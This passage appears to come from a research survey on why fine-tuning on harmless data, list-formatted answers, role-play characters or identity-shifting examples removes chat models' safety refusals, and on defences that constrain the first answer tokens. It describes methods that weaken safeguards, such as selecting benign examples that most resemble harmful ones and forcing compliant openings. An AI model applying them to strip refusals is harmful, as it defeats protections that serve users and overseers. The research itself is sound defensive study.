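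| Training data for Llama-2-7b-Chat | Answers scoring 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| The same 100, with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| 100 random Alpaca examples that ask for lists | 39.4% |
| 100 random Alpaca examples that involve mathematics | 56.3% |
| 100 Alpaca examples most like harmful ones, by activations | 71.0% |
| 100 Alpaca examples most like harmful ones, by gradients | 66.5% |
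| 100 openly harmful examples | 65.8% |
| All of Alpaca | 34.6% |

Fine-tuning on the 100 selected examples damaged the model's safety behavior about twice as much as fine-tuning on all of Alpaca, the dataset they came from. This comparison is loose because the full Alpaca run made one pass over its data and the others made five. The selected examples also did at least as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones.

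Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics, so He and colleagues tested the effect of list formatting. They reformatted the answers in the 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, and left the questions unchanged. The rate rose from 13.0 to 55.5 percent. The content of the answers hardly changed, so the layout must account for most of the difference.

They suggest this happens because training on list answers shifts the model's opening words away from an apology. A harmful how-to answer is often a list of numbered steps, and an answer that opens with "1." has already passed the point where Llama-2 would normally refuse. Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper tests this idea by keeping the model's first words from changing during training, on both harmless and harmful data.

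The effect of training on mathematics is harder to explain this way, because answers to harmful requests don't usually begin with arithmetic. Fine-tuning on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, still raised the rate to 41.0 percent. The choice of problems mattered here too. With the 100 problems least like harmful data, the rate was 19.4 percent, and the model's accuracy on new problems was almost the same as with the random set (19.2 percent against 21.0).

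Identifying the benign examples that most damage safety required comparing them with refusals as well as harmful answers. He and colleagues first ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful answers. Fine-tuning on the top 100 produced a harmful-answer rate of 46.6 percent, while the bottom 100 produced 53.1 percent. When the ranking also counted how far each example's gradient lay from those of refusals, the bottom 100 produced 3.8 percent. The damage therefore seems to depend on whether an example favors harmful answers over refusals.

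### Gradient conflict and general drift

He and colleagues' results suggest that some harmless examples push the weights in directions that undo safety training, which later papers call gradient conflict. *Benign Samples Matter!* supports a similar view, reporting that fine-tuning on 100 unusual harmless examples weakens safety in several models. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) proposes an overlap between the weight changes useful for a task and those that matter for safety. If conflict is the main cause, a developer could keep a model's refusals by leaving out the conflicting examples, but choosing data carefully would help much less if almost any change to the weights can weaken safety.

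Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tried to separate the two. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it with extra safety training on 100 random Alpaca examples and on the 100 that conflicted least with safety, as ranked by two methods.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 random examples | Least conflicting 100, He and colleagues' ranking | Least conflicting 100, outlier ranking |
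|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

After fine-tuning, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI was above 52 percent in every case, up from 6.2 percent for the released model and 0 for the other two. Guo and colleagues conclude that general drift is enough to cause the damage and that conflict makes it worse.

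The conclusion depends on whether the "least conflicting" examples really conflicted little. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the first ranking compares each example only with harmful answers. This one-sided version failed for Llama-2, where the bottom 100 examples produced a rate of 53.1 percent, almost the same as the 52.7 percent here. If they did leave out the comparison with refusals, their low-conflict set may contain a lot of conflict. The outlier ranking selects examples by how unusual they are, which is a different property, and for one of the three models its "safest" examples did more damage than random ones.

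The result for random examples does hold up, and it doesn't depend on ranking the examples. Fine-tuning on a hundred ordinary instructions removed most of a 2024 model's refusals. It had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose rate of harmful responses rose from 7.3 to 63.6 percent. Extra safety training on 256 examples gave no protection.

The same runs also damaged general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the released Llama fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent after 100 examples and to 28.0 percent after 5,000, where guessing would give about 25. This loss seems to fit the general drift explanation, although ability and refusals did not decline together. Between 100 and 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score fell by about half, while its attack success rate also fell slightly, from 75.4 to 71.2 percent. Qwen lost most of its refusals while its MMLU score dropped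 by less than five points.

The Llama model trained with LoRA had an attack success rate of 2.4 percent after 100 examples and 44.8 percent after 5,000, with a loss of only about three points on MMLU. A model can evidently lose refusals while keeping most of its knowledge, so if drift is the cause, it must damage refusals far more than other behavior.

### Why unrelated training might reach refusals

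It isn't obvious that training on arithmetic should affect refusals. Suppose refusals depend on $d$ directions in the space of a model's $n$ weights. On average, a random change to the weights would have only $d/n$ of its squared length in those directions. For 100 directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in 80 million.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this reassurance fails because training does not move the weights in a straight line. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the safety-trained model and $g$ the gradient of the new task's loss at that point. After a short training time $t$, the weights have moved by

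$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

The first term is the initial push, which may miss the sensitive directions entirely. The second term describes how the push changes as the weights move, and nothing keeps that change out of the sensitive directions. Let $\gamma$ be the strength of its component there, weighted by how sensitive those directions are. The weights then drift into them by about $\gamma t^2/2$ on the same weighted scale. Close to the original weights, the loss of safety is half the square of this drift, so early in training it is at least roughly

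$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by sixteen. A developer who checked the model early would see almost no damage, and a method that only steers the initial updates away from the sensitive directions would not prevent the later drift.

Springer and colleagues call the resulting damage structurally inevitable, but their proof shows this only under three conditions. The sensitive directions must be few, fine-tuning must at first barely move the weights along them, and $\gamma$ must be large enough to matter. They found evidence for the first condition in real models. The argument depends most on the third, which they did not measure because doing so requires too much compute for models of this size. The proof also assumes very small, continuous steps, whereas some of the collapses in this literature took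 a few large ones.

Their experiments tested a simpler measure, the overlap between the finished weight change and the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap separated most of the damaging datasets from the mild ones, but the damaging datasets it identified included bad medical advice and risky financial advice, which are not harmless. It did not clearly separate the 100 Alpaca examples selected by He and colleagues' method, the case that most needs explaining. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear throughout.

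In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved in the direction that openly harmful training would have taken them. The weights moved quickly at first, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the weights moved more slowly, and the score dropped below 1. This fits the general idea that the damage comes late, though it looks more like crossing a threshold than following a fourth-power curve.

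It's less clear that the model was moving toward anything specifically harmful. Training on harmful examples also teaches a model to answer directly and in the style of the dataset, and training on Dolly may teach some of the same things. A third direction, taken from training on different harmless data, would have helped to distinguish a shift toward harmfulness from these shared effects.

Guo and colleagues offer a more specific geometric account, in which harmless training disrupts how the last layers route harmful requests to refusals. After training on 100 examples, one measure of how sensitive refusals are to weight changes rose 11.2-fold in the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. This rise may be more a symptom of lost refusals than their cause, because the measure comes from the gradient of the refusal text's log-probability. That gradient is close to zero when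 the model is nearly certain to refuse and tends to grow as it becomes less certain.

### Harmless questions that the model wrongly refused

Chat models sometimes refuse a harmless question because it sounds dangerous. Training a model to answer such questions replaces refusals with answers, as training on openly harmful data does. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, investigated when this training also leads the model to answer harmful questions.

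Researchers added alarming keywords to ordinary instructions, kept the ordinary answers, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the result. Before training, the model refused 94 percent of the training questions when four keywords were placed together at the end of each instruction, and 91 percent when the same four were scattered through the text. After training, the model trained with the keywords at the end answered 5 percent of AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase, while the model trained with scattered keywords answered 69 percent.

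This is probably because keywords in a fixed place offer a shortcut. The model can learn to ignore whatever comes at the end and otherwise keep refusing. When the keywords could be anywhere, that rule doesn't work, and it is easier for the model to refuse less in general. A single scattered keyword offered no shortcut either, but the model had initially refused only 33 percent of those questions, and its later rate on AdvBench was 11 percent. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the training generalizes only when the model had many refusals to unlearn and no narrow way to unlearn them.

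They ran each condition once, and counting every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful can overstate harm. In another of their experiments, 94 percent of answers contained no refusal phrase, but the mean harm score was only 2.47 out of 5. A better-controlled test used four rewritten versions of the same 100 questions, with identical answers. The more questions in a version the model had initially refused, the higher its mean harm score was after training on that version. The initial refusal rates were 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent, and the corresponding harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Training on the original questions left the score at 1.00.

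Both explanations can account for this. Under the mechanism explanation, training weakened a general tendency to refuse, even though the refusals it corrected were mistakes. A defender of the character explanation could say that the model mistook these questions for harmful ones, so the training examples showed it a speaker who helps with requests that seem harmful. The defender would then need to explain why the fixed keywords didn't imply the same speaker. A reasonable answer is that they implied a speaker who ignores irrelevant text at the end of a prompt.

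However, *Safety Offset Learning* doesn't explain the ordinary benign results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 2 percent of the 100 Alpaca questions selected by He and colleagues' method, so training on them could correct almost no refusals. That training still raised the model's mean harm score on AdvBench to 1.59, compared with 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca data, so something else about those examples must have weakened refusals.

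### Why the results vary so much

Two of these papers seem to contradict each other about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate to about 75 percent. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained it on a cleaned version of Alpaca and got a mean harm score of 1.13, which indicates almost complete refusal. Identity-shifting data had similarly little effect, with scores between 1.00 and 1.26 on AdvBench for three newer models. The training method probably explains much of the difference. Wang, Hu and colleagues describe using LoRA in their controlled comparisons, and Guo and colleagues also found hardly any effect from 100 examples when they used LoRA.

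LoRA doesn't protect every model. Springer and colleagues trained two small models with and without LoRA and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the models' answers to AdvBench from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (summaries of dialogues) | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
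| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |

Of the three unselected datasets, word problems damaged safety behavior the most in Qwen and the least in Llama, so no single ranking of the datasets from safe to dangerous holds for both models. Fine-tuning Llama with LoRA on either the word problems or the summaries did no damage.

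Models also differ in how often they refuse harmful requests before fine-tuning. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, as released, already complies with about 70 percent of them. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that larger and less stable weight updates generally reduced refusals more, while additional passes through Alpaca did not reliably reduce them further.

Some of the variation comes from the judges. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. Harmfulness generally rose during the first pass or two over the data and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as harmful as they started, and only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average.

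Two of the datasets consist of multiple-choice or yes/no questions, and models trained on them often answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, marked many of these replies as unsafe. Answering "B" to a request for malware isn't a refusal, but it is harmless. Some reports of lost safety after narrow training may therefore reflect incoherent replies rather than harmful ones.

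### What kind of speaker gives harmless answers

Harmless data is the harder case for the character explanation because it does not describe a new character, and the original Assistant would also have answered the questions in it.

One possible reply is that a long run of compliant answers itself implies a compliant character. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *DataShield* that harmless fine-tuning raises a model's overall compliance, which is at least what this reply would predict.

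*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) provides some evidence that a compliant persona can suppress refusals. Zhong and Li found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations that distinguishes compliant from non-compliant personas, and strengthened it while the model responded to harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent. The compliant direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so it was not simply the refusal direction reversed.

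Over half the resulting answers were degenerate, however, and only 42 percent counted as real compliance. The questions used to find the direction also included requests for facts without warnings, so the direction may represent a character less than it represents an instruction not to refuse. The experiment also changed the activations of a model that had not been fine-tuned. It shows that a persona-like direction can switch off refusals, but not whether training on Alpaca moves a model along that direction.

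He and colleagues' results are a more serious problem for the reply. Their sets of 100 Alpaca examples were all equally compliant, yet the rate of harmful responses ranged from 3.8 to 71.0 percent depending on which examples they chose. Rewriting the answers as lists quadrupled the rate without making the answers more compliant. A defender of the reply would have to argue that numbered lists suggest a less scrupulous speaker than paragraphs do. Perhaps they suggest a more impersonal one, but it's hard to believe that anyone would have predicted this.

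The mechanism explanation accounts better for the effect of the list data, because training on lists teaches the model a way to begin answers that competes with its usual refusal opening. It explains the effect of the mathematics data less well. These experiments measured only harmful answers, refusals and ability. Self-descriptions and other traits would be better evidence.

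## Holding the first words of the answer in place

Fine-tuning on harmless answers weakened Llama-2's refusals far more when the answers were rewritten as numbered lists, which suggests that fine-tuning does much of its harm at the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning two chat models while keeping the first few tokens of each answer close to what the original model would have written. The models kept most of their refusals, both with renaming examples and with harmless task data. This is good evidence that the two kinds of fine-tuning weaken refusals through a common cause, though the paper's control runs make the evidence weaker for harmless data than for renaming.

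### Refusals in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues first gave the HEx-PHI requests to base models. When they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama-2's base model and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma's. With only "I apologize," the rate was about 14 percent for both models, perhaps because a model can apologize and still help. Nobody had trained these models to refuse, so they must have learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

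Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin. To see whether it does, the team paired each of the 330 requests with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave a chat model and its base model the same request and the same first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next token. The KL divergence measures how far apart those probabilities are:

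$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities, and large if the chat model gives high probability to tokens that the base model gives very low probability. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

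A small calculation shows why it would be fragile. Split a harmful answer to request $x$ into a compliant opening $c$ and the harmful remainder $h$. Its probability is

$$P(c, h \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\times P(h \mid x, c)$$

Suppose that, given a harmful request, a base model produces a compliant opening with probability 0.7 and then completes the answer with probability 0.95. The probability of the full answer is the product, about 0.67. If safety training cuts the probability of the opening to 0.001 and leaves the second probability alone, the product falls to about 0.001, and the model seems safe. If fine-tuning then raises the probability of the opening to 0.8, the product rises to 0.76, although the way the model continues a compliant opening hasn't changed.

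Raising the probability of the opening from 0.001 to 0.8 takes an increase of only about 8.3 in its log-odds. The ten renaming examples raised Llama's score for the first word of their fixed opening by about that much. If safety training had also cut the second factor, say to 0.02, the same fine-tuning would have produced a harmful answer less than 2 percent of the time.

The second factor is lower in real models than in this example. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a fully harmful answer 42.1 percent of the time when the first five tokens of one were supplied, and 57.0 percent of the time when forty were. The model recovered from a harmful opening fairly often, so its safety training had affected more than the opening, though it did not extend very far past it.

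### Why safety training stays near the surface

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that start explaining a crime and then refuse. Training by reward has the same gap, because the model is scored on its own answers. Once those answers reliably begin with a refusal, the model almost never produces a harmful beginning for the reward to penalize.

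*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model learns more from the opening of a refusal than from the rest. When a model trains on a target token to which it already gives probability $p$, training raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. The base model is unlikely to open with a refusal, so training raises the scores of those first tokens strongly. Once the refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so it has less to learn.

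Their theorem assumes that $p$ gets close to 1 at later positions. When they measured it on two Llama base models, it rose sharply after the first tokens and then leveled off. They argue that values around 0.5 count as high, since a refusal can continue in many equivalent ways. But at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, which explains why learning concentrates on the opening but not why it would stop there.

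*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow safety behavior to the loss function that all these training methods share. It argues that because early tokens influence every later prediction, the weights behind them receive more of the training signal. The loss function can't be the whole cause, because Qi and colleagues produced much deeper safety behavior with an ordinary loss and different data. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the new model completed it harmfully 2.8 percent of the time, down from 42.1 percent before this training.

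### Constraining the early tokens

If fine-tuning removes refusals by changing the opening, then protecting the opening should preserve them. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective so that the push toward each target token weakens as the model moves away from its original behavior. Their formula amounts to multiplying the push at position $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

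Here $r_t$ is the target token's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the constraint is. At the start of fine-tuning $r_t$ is 1, so the weight is 1 and the constraint has no effect. Once a token has become ten times as likely, a strict setting of $\beta_t = 2$ cuts the weight to 0.02, while a loose setting of 0.1 leaves it at 0.89. The team constrained the first five tokens of each answer much more tightly than the rest, so the model could still learn a new task but couldn't greatly change how it began its answers.

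They also used a warm-up, which keeps the first few updates small. Without one, a large early update could damage the refusals before the constraint took effect. The table shows the effect of each measure separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The paper's main text describes its attack success rate as the share of harmful answers, but an appendix specifies that only answers scored 5 out of 5 count, as in the 2023 experiments.

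| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 renaming examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| SAMSum (summaries of dialogues) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

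With both measures, the success rate fell from 79.5 to 8.1 percent after identity-shifting fine-tuning and from 23.4 to 3.2 percent after training on SAMSum. The original model's rate was 0 percent with the renaming prompt and 1.5 percent without it. The constrained model still learned to summarize almost as well as the unconstrained one (50.1 against 51.7 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries), but it lost about four points of accuracy on the word problems.

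Renaming gave a similar result in Gemma, where the rate fell from 83.6 to 9.1 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the three harmless datasets had raised Gemma's rate only from 1.8 percent to between 2.0 and 2.9 percent, so there was hardly any damage to prevent, and those results are weak evidence either way. The evidence about benign fine-tuning therefore comes from two datasets and one model.

### How much the two kinds of fine-tuning share

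For SAMSum, the warm-up alone produced nearly all of the safety gain, and the constraint alone had no measurable effect. Qi and colleagues' conclusion that the gains come mostly from the constraint is right for the openly harmful data but not for the summaries.

In another control run, they applied the loose constraint to every token, without the extra strictness on the first five. The rate was 41.6 percent after the renaming examples and 3.9 percent after SAMSum. Adding the strictness lowered these to 8.1 and 3.2 percent. Protecting the opening therefore greatly reduced the rate after identity shifting, but made a negligible difference after training on harmless data once the early updates were small.

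The warm-up result doesn't rule out a common cause, since the early updates may do their damage at the first words of the answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to begin ordinary answers with a cheerful offer of help, and it gave that phrase very high probability. The summaries and database queries in the fine-tuning data start directly with the answer. Qi and colleagues measured the gradient at each position and found it far larger at the first few tokens, where training had to replace that phrase. They suggest that this correction also affects the refusal openings, which occupy the same positions.

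The timing fits this explanation. On SAMSum, the success rate reached 22.1 percent after ten updates, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5 percent. On the database queries, it went from 13.6 percent after ten updates to 14.9 percent at the end. At least for Llama-2, the explanation accounts for the results on harmless datasets better than slow drift does. If it is right, a harmless dataset should do much less damage when its answers keep the model's usual cheerful opening, which would be easy to test.

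If both kinds of fine-tuning changed only the opening of an answer, the model that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from harmful beginnings should have resisted both. It resisted harmless data well, with a rate of 2.1 percent after SAMSum and 3.8 percent after the database queries, but the rate was still 53.9 percent after the renaming examples. Identity shifting seems to have changed how the model continues an answer as well as how it begins one. I would not rely on the exact gap, because the extra training also included many plain refusals and may have strengthened safety in general.

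Experiments that supply the refusal instead of protecting it gave consistent results. Guo and colleagues took models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples and made every answer start with a fixed refusal-style opening, which cut the attack success rate by 50 percent without changing the weights. Leong and colleagues found about the same reduction in a Llama model trained on the renaming examples. But in base models that had never had safety training, a good refusal opening removed nearly all harmful answers. The fine-tuned models were worse at continuing a refusal than models that had never learned to refuse, so the damage can't be confined to the opening. Although the models, openings and prompts differed between these experiments, the gap between the fine-tuned and base models is large.

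In *No, of Course I Can!* (2025), Kazdan and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove refusals despite defenses on the first tokens, so an account of safety behavior based only on those tokens is incomplete. They also report that earlier attacks with harmless-looking data consistently fail if an aligned model writes the beginning of the answer. This is a better result for the defense than the 50 percent reductions, possibly because an opening written for the specific request is harder to abandon than a fixed phrase.

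### A compliant opening as evidence about the speaker

The persona selection model predicts much of the evidence so far, even though that evidence may sound like support for the mechanism explanation, in which refusal is a habit of beginning answers in a certain way. Marks and colleagues discuss strings of near-gibberish that make a model begin its answer compliantly. They write that the model then infers from this opening that the Assistant is most likely complying, and continues accordingly. On this account, the opening matters because it is evidence about who is speaking and what that speaker is doing.

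Bayes' rule puts this more exactly. After an opening $c$, the odds that the speaker is one who complies are

$$\frac{P(\text{complies} \mid c)}{P(\text{refuses} \mid c)} = \frac{P(\text{complies})}{P(\text{refuses})}\times\frac{P(c \mid \text{complies})}{P(c \mid \text{refuses})}$$

A speaker who is about to refuse almost never begins with "Of course", so the last ratio is very large and can outweigh a high initial probability of refusal. The same reasoning explains why a base model continues a refusal that someone else began. It also accounts for the KL measurements, because a chat model and a base model start with different priors about the speaker, but several tokens of a harmful answer would give both the same strong evidence, so their predictions should converge.

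Marks and colleagues think the gibberish strings exploit faults in the underlying network, so that it simulates the Assistant badly rather than replacing it. They compare this to changing a character's behavior by getting the story's author drunk.

The idea allows two explanations of what fine-tuning does. Training might change the Assistant into someone who complies, which would produce the compliant openings. Or training might teach only the opening, from which the model would infer a complying speaker afresh in each answer, with the Assistant's usual character otherwise unchanged. The second explanation is close to the mechanism explanation, because the damage to the weights is narrow and the persona affects the answer only after the opening. A model damaged in this way should still describe itself as the old assistant when the question doesn't trigger the new opening.

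The constraint Qi and colleagues used was loose after the fifth token, so a model may have learned to give its new name and promise obedience while still refusing about 92 percent of the time. If it did, that would be evidence against the view that refusals vanish because the model takes on the new identity. The paper reports how well the models learned the harmless tasks, but not what the renamed models said about themselves, which could have shown whether this happened.

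Lyu and colleagues explain the same continuations without appealing to a persona. On their account, a model trained to predict text tends to continue whatever kind of answer has already begun. To test this explanation against the persona one, researchers would need openings that commit the answer equally strongly to a topic but suggest different speakers.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) made a similar comparison in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, using a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fixed the opening sentence of the reasoning and sampled fifteen continuations. In one case, sentences with nearly the same meaning produced average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main difference was whether the speaker seemed to have a question of its own or to be reporting someone else's request. An effect of who is speaking would be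 expected under the persona reading. But another sentence in which the speaker seemed to have its own question led mostly to refusal, and the model may simply have learned which openings went with which outcomes in the text it was trained to imitate.

A finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also fits the persona reading. Partway through a long answer, its experiments re-insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal assessment of safety shows up clearly at that marker but only weakly in the tokens of the answer itself. The marker may return the model to the Assistant persona, or safety training may have tied the model's safety checks to the marker because refusals always came right after it.

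### Models that reason before they answer

Most of the evidence for shallow safety alignment comes from chat models that start answering immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often a long one, so they can assess a request before starting the answer. Whether they do depends on the model and the request.

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked at requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. For a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The models also differ in size, so training may not be the only cause of the difference.

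Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found less deliberation in GPT-OSS-20B and three other open models. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one refusal and one non-refusal, the classifier scored the refusal higher 84 to 95 percent of the time. After about a fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. The two results are compatible because Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests on which the reasoning made a difference, while Ri and colleagues used a broad sample.

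Predictions of the outcome from the word at that first position were close to chance. So the decision in these models often comes early without being visible in the opening words. This differs from shallowness in Qi and colleagues' sense, and it makes a defense that only preserves the opening words look less promising.

In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, too, the opening words don't determine whether the model refuses. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models begin most of their responses to harmful requests with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they end up refusing. By Bayes' rule, an opening that complying and refusing speakers use about equally often has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it provides almost no evidence about which one is speaking. An affirmative word alone is therefore not enough to produce a complying character.

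Changing that word still had a large effect. When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related token, the attack success rate fell from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in the distilled Llama model and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in a distilled Qwen model. A full eight-token sentence about putting safety first lowered the rates slightly less, to 10.5 and 24.6 percent. If the opening worked only as evidence about the speaker, the explicit sentence should have worked at least as well as the single token.

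Studies differ somewhat on where these distilled models lose their refusals. Yang and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusal drops at the first token of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found that a refusal signal stays high through the reasoning and collapses in the last few tokens before the answer. The two teams measured different things. Yin and colleagues trained their classifier on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so its high scores during the reasoning may partly reflect a harmful topic. They found little or no collapse in better-aligned models, including Qwen3-Thinking.

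Training can also change where safety behavior appears in an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess each request before deciding whether to help. The KL divergence between its versions with and without safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The concentration of this divergence in the first few tokens therefore results from how developers have usually trained refusals, and a model trained differently could lose its refusals by a different route.

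## Changing the name or the prompt without training obedience

The ten renaming examples both gave the model a new name and taught it to obey, and Qi and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models only under the training prompt. Later experiments vary these factors separately. A model can learn to speak as someone else and still refuse, but how often it refuses depends heavily on the persona it learned. Models usually lose the most refusals under the training prompt, though part of the loss often remains under other prompts.

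### Role-play fine-tuning

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on 95 characters, most of them from films and books. They used data from RoleBench, a collection of general instructions and questions about each character, meant to teach the character's knowledge and voice, not obedience. The models' average refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 98.5 to 74.8 percent. Their role-play score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.6 to 27.3.

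The average drop is hard to interpret, because fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can reduce a model's refusals by at least as much. The differences between characters are more informative.

| Character | Harmful requests refused | Training examples flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Queen Catherine, a shrewd but compassionate ruler | 94.0% | 27.2% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% | 19.7% |
| Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% | 41.3% |
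| Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street* | 23.5% | 40.4% |

The Queen Catherine model refused about as often as the original model, which refused between 91.4 and 98.5 percent of requests, depending on the test set. So a new identity is not always enough to remove refusals.

The character explanation predicts this pattern, since a murderer has less reason to refuse than a queen. But the villains' training data also differed in ways that could affect a refusal mechanism directly. Zhao and colleagues flagged a training example as unsafe if a prompt for a dishonest, lawless version of the character raised the example's probability more than an ordinary role prompt did. Gaston's flagged answers were more abrasive and exaggerated than his other answers, and learning to open with a boast competes with opening with "I cannot". The flagged share doesn't fully explain the pattern,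 though, because Gaston had slightly more flagged data than Krueger, yet his model refused almost twice as often.

Some of the answers that replaced refusals weren't harmful. The judge, GPT-4o, decided only whether an answer explicitly rejected the request. When a user asked what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink, one Gaston model joked about it and boasted about himself. That counted as a failure to refuse, although the answer would be little help to someone planning a poisoning.

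For ten of the characters, Zhao and colleagues also tried a penalty that kept the model close to its original behavior on the flagged examples. These models imitated their characters about as well as before (26.9 against 26.6 on the overlap score) but refused 92.5 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 76.4 percent without the penalty. The models could therefore learn the roles without most of the drop in refusals. This result could still fit the character explanation if the penalty made each character milder, a change that a word-overlap score would hardly detect.

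The size of the effect varies between models. On HEx-PHI, full fine-tuning on the same ten characters reduced the refusal rate from 95.3 to 73.2 percent in Llama-3, from 92.0 to 78.6 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 99.7 to 92.1 percent in Gemma-2-9B. LoRA reduced refusals less than full fine-tuning did in Llama-3, but more in Gemma-2.

A role can also weaken refusals without any training. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models prompted to play a persona were more likely to follow harmful requests than models with no persona, and also refused more harmless requests. The difference on harmful requests shrank as conversations went on. Some of the damage from role-play fine-tuning may therefore come from playing any role at all.

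Which trait a model learns seems to matter outside fiction too. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on a less agreeable persona left four models at least as safe as before. Training on general empathetic conversations often made them less safe, and one such dataset made three of the four easier to jailbreak. An accommodating character should be easier to persuade, which could explain these results. But the mechanism explanation can also account for them, because disagreeable answers may begin more like refusals.

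### Removing the claim to be an AI

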